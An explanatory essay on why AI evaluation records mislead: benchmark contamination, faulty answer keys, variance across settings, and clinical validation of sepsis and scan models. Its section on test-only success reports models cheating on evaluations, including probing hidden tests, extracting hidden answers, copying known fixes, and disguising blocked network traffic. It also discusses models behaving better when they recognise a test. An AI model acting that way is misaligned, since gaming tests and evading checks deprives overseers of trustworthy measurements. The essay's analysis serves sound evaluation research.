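Language models make leakage harder to prevent because companies train them on a large part of the public internet. SWE-bench tests models on bugs that programmers reported and fixed in open-source projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests that the programmers wrote at the time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that engineers checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had one of its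 models question three others about each problem over 15 rounds, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did so for a problem when given only the problem's identifier.

Remembering a problem from training helps a model most when the tests are unfair. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail unless it happened to use that name. If the roughly 82 faulty problems were all unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84% on the whole benchmark. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems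 that it considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning mentioned which version of the software had introduced the option that the tests required.

The audit doesn't show how much contamination raises scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but they might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. The engineers also looked only at problems that a model had failed, so they did not learn how many of the other 362 had tests that accepted a wrong solution.

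### Errors in the answer key

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks have serious faults. An automated review supervised by researchers flagged 200 tasks, and engineers who checked the suspect tasks by hand flagged 249. Success rates on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

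Most faults of this kind reject correct work, which makes a model look worse than it is. The faults that matter for a clean record are those that pass incorrect work. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a new cache, a store of recent results, but tested only how it handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

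Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the work. To check a repair, they gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the change only if that engineer's program passed. By their count, the tests missed part of what a task required in 34 cases and the instructions gave away the solution in 22. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing four.

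Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by reading the failed attempts of Claude Opus 5 and an OpenAI model, both of which they later scored. Correcting the tasks that one model fails tends to help that model more than others. Engineers checked every suspected fault, but this search added 39 tasks to the list, more than the 16 or so tasks (2.5 points) that separated the top four models. They say that small differences at the top are not differences in ability.

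Experts can get the answers wrong even when they write the questions specifically for a test. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by mathematicians, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a higher final count of 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June 2026, or 42% of the original 350.

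A perfect score is suspicious when the answer key contains errors. Suppose the hospital's doctors labeled 60 scans as showing something dangerous but were wrong about one in 20 of them. An accurate model would disagree with the doctors on about three of these scans and be marked wrong, so it would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If it gets one anyway, the hospital should ask whether the model had learned from these doctors' answers or whether anyone had dropped the difficult scans.

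### Succeeding in ways that work only in the test

Models that can run programs and search the web can also pass a test by getting the answer or the mark without doing the task. METR (2026) measured this while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model secretly put code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

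METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards the attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Several of the longest tasks then have no data at all.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

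METR does not regard any of these three estimates as robust. Running the same tasks more often would narrow each interval but leave the estimates about as far apart, because they differ in what they count as a success. METR concluded from the general trend and from other scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers also had to approve METR's report, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

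To choose between the rules, METR would have to know how many of the cheated tasks the model could have completed honestly. Two tests on SWE-Bench Pro give rough estimates. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied known solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access, the model still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, covers 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the project history was removed and internet access was restricted. That implies that the model could still solve around three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up.

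Counting every such success as a failure would therefore have considerably understated these models' ability, and counting them all as successes would have overstated it. The proportion may well be lower on METR's longest tasks, which are harder. The useful score for a hospital or any other user is the one the model gets under the conditions in which they will use it. A programmer with a known bug may be glad if the model finds an existing fix, but this won't help a programmer whose bug is new.

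The same fault can affect models very differently. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% in the stricter test. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Jain's runs, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that it lost 6.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro when the future project history was removed from the files. Different instructions may explain some of the discrepancy, since Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when he told them to keep working without stopping.

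Blocking the known routes helps but may leave others open. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, hid the project history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but it warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that more powerful models may find other ways. Dan and colleagues instead blocked every connection except the one to the model. One model then disguised a request for outside software as traffic on that connection, but the system refused it. They also marked each program on a fresh copy of the test machine, because a model could get full marks on the original by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED".

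### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. In one of Jain's examples, a model could not reproduce a bug from 2019 because the test machine had a later version of the program. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use, with 1,000 conversations and task records from 61 sources. On a scale where chance scores 0.5, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may do better, and METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

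A model that recognises a test inflates its record only if it then performs or behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of the trials and never fails on those. Only the remaining trials are evidence of its failure rate in use, so the upper bound after n clean trials becomes about 3/(n(1 − r)). If r is 0.9, 3,000 clean trials give a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%, and if r is 1, they give no bound.

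A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will both produce clean records in tests they can recognise. Running more of these tests does not help, because the likelihood ratio between the two models is 1 after ten trials and still 1 after 10,000, so by Bayes' rule the record does not favour either. For this reason, METR would worry if a future model showed much less open cheating than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too.

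Errors from leaked answers also persist when more tasks are added. On 731 independent tasks, a score of 87.1% has a margin of error of 2.4 points either way. Ten times as many tasks would reduce the margin to 0.8 points, but the score would still be 14 points higher than the one Jain measured when the model couldn't access the answers.

A scan model can have the same problem even if it cannot recognize a test. If the hospital exported its 3,000 images after doctors had read them, some might carry an arrow or a measurement next to the dangerous finding. The model could rely on these marks, which new scans lack, just as the Covid-19 model relied on the space above patients' shoulders.

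### What to check, and in what order

The hospital should first test the model on scans that nobody has used before, preferably straight from the machine. Even a few hundred can expose a badly inflated record. If the model misses one finding in 50 scans, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 new independent scans is only 0.2%. If it misses one in 1,000, the 300 scans will probably show no misses, and the hospital will have confirmed only that the rate is below about 1%.

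If the model does worse on the new scans, the developers could reply that those scans were harder. The hospital can test this by having the same doctors read a sample of both sets. Recht and colleagues did a small version of this test for CIFAR-10 and found that people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, although the models did worse. This made it less likely that the new images were just bad photographs.

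New items may still resemble what the model has seen, so the hospital should find out when the model's training ended and test it on scans taken after that date, from patients whose earlier scans the developers did not have. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* applies a stronger version of this check to mathematics, using 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. An answer counts only if the model proves or disproves the claim in Lean, a program that checks each step, so no solution could have leaked and the grading doesn't rely on an answer key that might contain errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, but this doesn't show that its results elsewhere were inflated, because these problems are much harder than ordinary test questions. Using items from after the training date also doesn't prevent leaks if the model can search the web during the test, since people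 may have published the answers by then.

Keeping a test set private protects it for longer if the hospital knows who has had access. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 FrontierMath problems private, but OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to some of them. Running a private test on a developer's own computers also reveals the questions to the developer. Outsiders, however, cannot check private questions for mistakes. Anyone can inspect the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and several groups found faults in them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the test before OpenAI did, after finding that some models copied solutions from the project history. A hospital with a private set should have a few doctors who did not help label it review a sample.

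Last, the hospital should ask the developers for a log of every time they used the 3,000 scans. The log should list each version they tried, including those they abandoned, and record whether they saw only a total score or the individual misses. If it lists 20 versions, all fixed before anyone saw a result, the hospital can use the bound of 0.2% for independent scans and then allow for the ten scans per patient. If the developers used the misses to adjust the model, no simple correction will make those scans a fair test, and the hospital should count only scans collected after the final version was complete. It should do the same if the developers kept no log.

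## When new settings count for more than more trials

Suppose the hospital's checks have found nothing wrong, and the model has read 3,000 fresh scans from the five hospitals without a miss. Its developers can spend a few months checking more scans from those hospitals, or they can test the model at a sixth. A sixth hospital would be a new setting, meaning a place, population, period or manner of use that may change the failure rate. Its technicians may position patients differently, its machines may be older and its patients may be sicker. More scans from the first five hospitals would not show whether these differences change the failure rate.

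### How far more trials can go

The value of a new setting depends on between-setting variation, which is how much the true failure rate differs from one setting to another. Suppose an evaluator picks k settings at random, runs n independent trials in each and averages the k success rates. A setting's observed rate can differ from the overall average because its true rate is unusually high or low. This adds a variance of τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates. The n trials are also only a sample, which adds σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome. Averaging over k settings divides both by k, so

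variance of the average = τ²/k + σ²/(kn).

More trials in the same settings reduce only the uncertainty from chance variation within settings. Let σ² be the variance between trials within a setting, and τ² the variance in success rate between settings. Once there are more than σ²/τ² trials per setting, more than half of the uncertainty comes from differences between settings. For a model that is right 90% of the time, σ² is about 0.09. If its success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between settings, τ² is 0.0025, and the two sources of uncertainty are equal at about 36 trials per setting.

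| Settings | Trials in each | Total trials | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 180 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 600 | 3,000 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 36 | 360 | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 0.9 points |

Here 360 trials in ten settings estimate the average as precisely as unlimited trials in five. The formula is the design effect again, with settings as the clusters, so a fixed number of trials gives a more precise average when spread over more settings.

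A new setting usually costs more than a new trial because it requires getting permission and connecting the model to another hospital's records. If opening a setting costs as much as c trials, running √(c × σ²/τ²) trials in each setting gives the most precise average for a given budget. That is 60 trials when c = 100 and 120 when c = 400. Running 600 trials per setting would make sense only if a new setting cost as much as 10,000 trials.

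### The average and the next setting

A hospital that buys the model will use it in one setting, where the failure rate may be far from the average. The hospital therefore needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true rate in one new setting, rather than a confidence interval for the average. Even someone who knew the average exactly would be wrong about a new setting by roughly τ, the standard deviation of the true rates across settings. With plenty of trials in each of k settings, the variance of the prediction error is τ²(1 + 1/k), while the variance of the estimated average is τ²/k.

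Suppose an evaluator measures success in five settings and finds an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 90% plus or minus 6 points, but the 95% prediction interval for the rate in a new setting is 90% plus or minus 15. The hospital's own rate could therefore be as low as 75%, though it can't exceed 100%. With fifty settings and the same standard deviation, the margins would be 1.4 and 10 points. Adding more settings would keep shrinking the margin for the average, but the margin for a new setting would stay close to 10 points.

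### A sepsis model in new hospitals

The most widely used prediction model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much the setting can matter. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops the condition scores higher than a random patient who does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

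Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64) in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large between two samples of this size. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests of the model's first version.

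Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, and it did better than the first version in all four. Its AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with margins of error of about 0.01 or less. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which are close to the typical score in the new study but vary much less between sites.

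If the four systems were a random sample of hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the average AUC would run from 0.79 to 0.93, and the prediction interval for a fifth system from 0.62 to 0.97 (both calculated on the log-odds scale, which keeps them below 1). A fifth system could therefore have an AUC as poor as the one Michigan measured for the first version. The prediction interval is so wide because four systems give a very uncertain estimate of τ. It may still be too narrow, since the four were the researchers' own institutions and all had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it.

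A hospital could improve its prediction by finding out why the scores differ. In the two systems with lower AUCs, 39% and 44% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% and 60% in the other two. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital, which are harder to diagnose. A hospital that knows where its own cases begin can give more weight to results from similar systems.

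An AUC also doesn't show which score should trigger an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory could have set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60%.

### Five hospitals without a miss

The scan model missed nothing in any of the five hospitals, so its record gives no estimate of τ. The hospital can instead assume, more crudely, that each hospital either suits the model or does not, and that the developers picked the five at random. If a fraction q of all hospitals are unsuitable, the chance that all five suit the model is (1 − q)^5, which falls to 5% at q = 45%. At 95% confidence, then, up to 45% of all hospitals could be unsuitable. A sixth hospital with no misses would lower this bound to 39%, ten in all would lower it to 26%, and 29 would lower it to just under 10%. Another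 30,000 scans from the first five would leave it at 45%.

The 45% bound holds only if the test would have exposed any unsuitable hospital. Suppose the model misses one dangerous finding in five at an unsuitable hospital. If 2% of scans show something dangerous, each hospital contributed about 12 such scans. If those scans were independent trials, the model would catch all 12 findings at an unsuitable hospital 7% of the time (0.8^12), and dividing 45% by the remaining 93% raises the bound to 48%. But each patient had ten scans, so the 12 dangerous ones may have come from only two patients. The model would then catch both patients' findings 64% of the time at an unsuitable hospital, and the record would not even rule out that every hospital is unsuitable. The developers should collect scans from about 14 different patients with dangerous findings at each hospital before moving to the next.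 The model would catch all 14 findings at an unsuitable hospital only 4% of the time.

The assumption of a random draw is probably wrong too. Developers tend to test where they have partners, often large teaching hospitals with well-kept archives. The 45% bound would then apply only to such hospitals, and there would be no bound for a small rural clinic.

### Models that recognise the hospital

Adding a second hospital to a test can make a model look better than it is. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. The networks scored an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from a third hospital system in Indiana.

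The higher score depended on mixing images from the two hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861. Neural networks can easily tell the hospitals apart, and one that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of images. When they scored the pneumonia model separately at each hospital, it got only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

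To check this explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on patients in Indiana as on new patients from the two hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, it scored higher at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

The Indiana results are less precise than the others because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on two hospitals scored 0.815 there, with an interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756, so training on two may have helped, although the intervals overlap. The results more clearly show that testers should report each setting separately before averaging.

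Settings that look alike may still differ in ways that make a model fail. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, 2024) used five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 schizophrenia patients, to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. All five trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar information. The researchers scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on patients who did and did not reach remission. Guessing scores 0.50.

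The models averaged 0.72 on the patients used to build them, 0.60 on patients held back from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from the other trials. They beat chance in only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54, so more variety in training didn't help. Only three of the five models beat chance even within their own trial, so their scores had little room to fall on other trials. It may be very hard to predict who will respond to these drugs from the information the trials collected.

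### Models with equal records

A model can fail in a new setting even when its training data contain nothing misleading. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. They warn that these models may behave quite differently in other settings.

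Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. The spread grew less for photographs of objects in unusual places and positions, where the standard deviation was only about twice that on comparable ordinary photographs.

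D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies did about equally well on images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed more on a fifth type. Some extra variation is expected because the fifth type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but they found that this was unlikely to explain the whole difference (p = 0.007).

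Another 10,000 images from the four familiar cameras would not have shown which copy would do best on the fifth. If the training data had contained a misleading clue, such as a mark that doctors leave on suspicious images, every copy would probably have learned it, and testing one would have revealed the problem in the rest. With underspecification, each copy's flaws depend partly on chance, so one copy's success with the fifth camera is only weak evidence that another will succeed.

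### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Experiments with weather models show that some kinds of variety matter much more than others. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the neural network FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, another left out every sample with a strong tropical cyclone (Category 3 to 5), about a quarter of the total, and a third left out a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

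All versions of the model forecast global weather about equally well. The version trained without a random quarter of the data also did as well on Category 5 storms as the version trained on all of it. The version trained without any strong cyclones failed badly on them. A Category 5 storm has a central pressure below 970 hectopascals in these data, and this version's forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

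Removing strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean region did much less harm. When Sun and colleagues did this for the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast that storms there would intensify, though usually less accurately than the model trained on all the data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help at all, even though their pressures were just as low. Those storms get their energy in a different way, and their winds are related to pressure differently.

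Most of this concerns training, but the same reasoning applies to a track record. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as good as the full version at forecasting weaker ones. No number of weak storms could therefore have distinguished the two, but a few strong storms in either ocean would have. The weakness of the version trained without strong cyclones was also limited to one kind of forecast, since it predicted the storms' paths about as well as the other versions did.

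*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, another neural network, predicted cyclone paths better overall than conventional physics-based models between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on storms that turned suddenly. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* notes that extreme events are so rare that they contribute little to overall scores.

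Newer networks forecast strong cyclones better than earlier ones did. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a network called FGN predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, although it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network trained partly on a database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those that leading systems made at least a day closer to the event. These results are evidence that neural networks can forecast intense storms, but they don't show how well the networks would do on a storm stronger than any in their training data, because an average over three seasons mostly reflects more familiar storms.

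For the scan model, a sixth hospital with the same machines and the same kinds of patient as the first five may be as little use as another weak storm. The developers should ask what could make the model miss a finding, such as an older machine, a different image format or many patients with implants, and choose a hospital that has it. This is a good way to find a weakness, but they can't use the result to lower the 45% bound because they didn't choose the hospital at random. Random choice is better for estimating how many hospitals share a weakness.

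### Time, new versions and local testing

A new time period can also be a new setting. Programs that forecast demand for products worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought. This kind of change, in which old patterns stop holding, is called drift. In a hospital, the model itself may cause some drift. Doctors who receive sepsis alerts may order antibiotics and tests earlier, which changes both the data the model receives and the records testers use to decide who had sepsis.

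A model's track record may also stop applying after an update. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 of Epic's model was a regression with fixed weights, and version 2 is a collection of decision trees trained locally at each hospital. Results from version 1 are therefore almost no evidence about version 2, and version 2 at Emory is a slightly different model from version 2 at Michigan. According to Epic, 95 organisations used version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 still used version 1, so a hospital that reads about "the Epic model" has to check which version the results are for.

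When the change to its scan model is small, the hospital can still rely on part of the old record. On the same scans, the new version can miss a finding only where the old version also missed it or where the two disagree, so the new failure rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the old rate is at most 0.1% and the versions disagree on 0.05% of scans, the new rate is at most 0.15%. The hospital can measure disagreement by running both versions on a very large sample of new scans, because no doctor has to read them.

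In 2023 Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed that repeated local validation should replace external validation, the usual practice of testing a model once on data from elsewhere. The variance formula supports much of their case. If a hospital knew the exact average success rate across all other hospitals and used it to estimate its own, its error would have a variance of τ². If it used n trials of its own instead, the variance would be σ²/n. These are equal at n = σ²/τ², so in the example with 90% accuracy, a hospital can estimate its own rate as precisely from 36 local trials as from unlimited trials elsewhere. Averaging the two estimates with equal weights would reduce the standard error from 5 points to 3.5.

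External tests remain useful because they can show that a model performs poorly in new settings before anyone installs it. A small clinic may also have no practical alternative to them. If it reads 1,000 scans a year and 2% show something dangerous, it will see 20 dangerous findings a year, and even three years without a miss would only put an upper bound of about 5% on the model's miss rate.

Repeated checks protect a hospital against drift. Suppose a large hospital checks 30 dangerous findings a month. If the model's miss rate rose to 10%, the first month's check would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss. If the miss rate were at the hospital's limit of one in 200, the check would still reveal a miss in 14% of months, so a single miss should lead to a larger check before anyone withdraws the model. To find 30 dangerous scans without relying on the model, doctors would have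 to read about 1,500 scans chosen at random, nearly a fifth of the monthly total at a hospital that does 100,000 scans a year. This workload is probably the main obstacle to the proposal.

### What an independent team adds

The first Epic model's score fell partly because the hospital was new and partly because the researchers tested the model differently. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the researchers used a definition closer to the one in official statistics and ignored any score the model gave after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

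The Michigan study changed the hospital and the definition together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. Scoring the same patients under both definitions would have separated the two effects. But if Epic had tested its model at ten more hospitals using its own definition, it might well have got high scores at all of them.

We can treat the choices a team makes about definitions, exclusions and scoring as another source of variation. If these choices shift the measured success rate with a standard deviation of ω, and m teams share the testing equally, the variance of the average becomes

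ω²/m + τ²/k + σ²/(kn).

One team that tests a hundred hospitals reduces the second and third terms but leaves ω² unchanged. If ω is 5 points, the standard error cannot fall below 5 points until another team joins. The formula assumes that the teams make their choices independently. Two teams that both rely on billing codes may share the same error, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

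The 2026 study of version 2 may have an error of this kind. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's alerts may have prompted those orders. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which is reassuring. However, all four health systems used the same definition, so comparing their results could not have revealed the problem. A team could check for it by having doctors review the patients' charts. An independent team also has less reason to choose the version or test that makes the model look good, and is less likely to use items that leaked into training.

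### When more of the same is better

The case for testing in new settings is weaker when τ is small. If a model's success rate is about 90% and varies between settings with a standard deviation of one point, sampling error adds more uncertainty than the variation between settings until each setting has 900 trials. A factory that uses one fixed program to inspect one unchanging product under the same lights has no other setting to consider. The same is true of a hospital that has tested the model on its own machines and will never use it anywhere else, as long as its patients, its equipment and the model version stay the same.

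The number of trials also matters more when failures are rare. At a failure rate p, the variance of one outcome, σ², is about p. If the standard deviation of failure rates between hospitals, τ, is also about p, then σ²/τ² is roughly 1/p. For a rate of one in 10,000, differences between hospitals become the larger source of uncertainty only after 10,000 scans in each, when one would expect about one failure per hospital. With the scan model's 600 scans per hospital, sampling error contributes about 17 times as much variance as the differences between hospitals. The same holds for car crashes, which are also rare and whose rates may differ between cities.

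This argument fails if a few settings are much worse than the rest. Suppose the model misses a dangerous finding in one of every 100,000 scans at most hospitals, but at one hospital in 20, a quirk of the machines makes it miss half of all dangerous findings, which is one miss per 100 scans. The average over all hospitals is then about one miss per 2,000 scans, five times the limit. Five hospitals chosen at random would include none of the bad ones 77% of the time, and any number of further scans from those five would suggest that the model is extremely safe.

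A hospital that was not among the five should therefore begin with its own scans. Testing the model on 28 of its own patients with dangerous findings would give it about a 95% chance of detecting a fault that makes the model miss one in ten. If one patient in 50 has such a finding, doctors would have to read scans from about 1,400 patients to find those 28. If the model misses none, the hospital can stop worrying about a gross mismatch between the model and its scans. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about rare misses, and only a much longer record from the same machines can reduce it.

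## Why varied evidence should confirm more

A success at a sixth hospital seems better evidence that the scan model works everywhere than another success at one of the first five. The variance formula explains part of this, because an average over more settings is more precise. But people also prefer varied evidence when they aren't averaging anything. For example, a doctor who doubts a scan will often order a blood test instead of repeating the scan.

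Philosophers' variety-of-evidence thesis is that a more diverse set of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal (Claveau, 2013, *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*). Confirming a hypothesis here means making it more probable, not proving it. "Other things being equal" includes each piece of evidence being equally strong on its own.

Uniform evidence can mislead for a long time. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists named mesosomes. Schupbach recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that experimenters later found that mesosomes appeared or not depending on how the sample was prepared. More images of samples prepared in the original way would only have strengthened the mistaken belief that mesosomes were real structures.

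### Ruling out rival explanations

Paul Horwich argued in 1982 that varied evidence is better because it rules out more of the competing hypotheses. On his account, evidence is more varied the less probable it would be if the competing hypotheses were true.

Suppose a model has been tested on patients with dangerous findings at one hospital, one scan per patient. Someone claims that it works everywhere, and this claim has two rivals:

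- The claim: the model catches 99% of dangerous findings at every hospital.
- First rival: it catches only 50% at every hospital.
- Second rival: it catches 99% at this hospital and 50% elsewhere.

If all three start with the same probability and the trials are independent, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Successes so far | Works everywhere | Poor everywhere | Works only here |
|---|---|---|---|
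| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One here | 39.9% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Nine here | 49.9% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| Ten here | 50.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Nine here, one elsewhere | 66.4% | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| Nine here, five elsewhere | 96.8% | under 0.1% | 3.2% |

A tenth success at the old hospital raises the odds on the claim from 0.998 to 0.999, while a first success elsewhere would instead raise them to 1.98. The early trials at the old hospital were still useful because they nearly ruled out the idea that the model is poor everywhere. Further successes there add almost nothing, because the claim and its remaining rival predict the same results at that hospital, and no number of them can raise the probability of the claim above 50%.

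John Earman, and separately Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, explained the value of variety by how surprising the new evidence is. Bayes' rule can be written as

new probability = old probability × P(success if the claim is true) ÷ P(success).

After nine successes at one hospital, someone who uses the table should expect a tenth there with probability 98.9%, but a success elsewhere with probability only 74.5%. If the claim is true, either success has probability 99%. A tenth success at the same hospital therefore barely changes the claim's probability (99/98.9), while a success elsewhere raises it by about a third (99/74.5).

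This argument works cleanly when the hypothesis makes the evidence certain, as its proofs assume. Otherwise, surprising evidence may not support the hypothesis. If a scan is so blurred that even an excellent model would find the shadow only half the time, a success on it is fairly surprising. But that success doesn't support the hypothesis that the model is excellent if the rival hypotheses also predict success half the time.

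Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, object that Horwich's account isn't about variety. A recent tick bite and a characteristic rash point to Lyme disease much more clearly than vomiting and fever do, but they are not obviously a more varied pair of symptoms. On Horwich's definition, even a single symptom could be more varied than another single symptom. This is a fair complaint about the word "variety", but it matters less to a hospital, which wants evidence that distinguishes a good model from a bad one.

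### Independent sources of error

William Wimsatt defended variety on the grounds that methods that fail independently are less likely to all mislead us than any one of them is. If each of n methods misleads us with probability p, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them mislead us is only pⁿ. For example, if two independent models each miss one finding in 20, both will miss only one in 400.

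Physicists relied on this reasoning in 2011, when the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light and its team said it looked forward to independent measurements. The ICARUS experiment could supply a partly independent one, because it used a different detector but the same neutrino beam from CERN, the European physics laboratory. Agreement between the two would have been evidence against a fault in OPERA's detector, but not against a fault in the beam. But ICARUS found no sign that the neutrinos travelled faster than light, and OPERA's researchers traced their result to faults in their own equipment.

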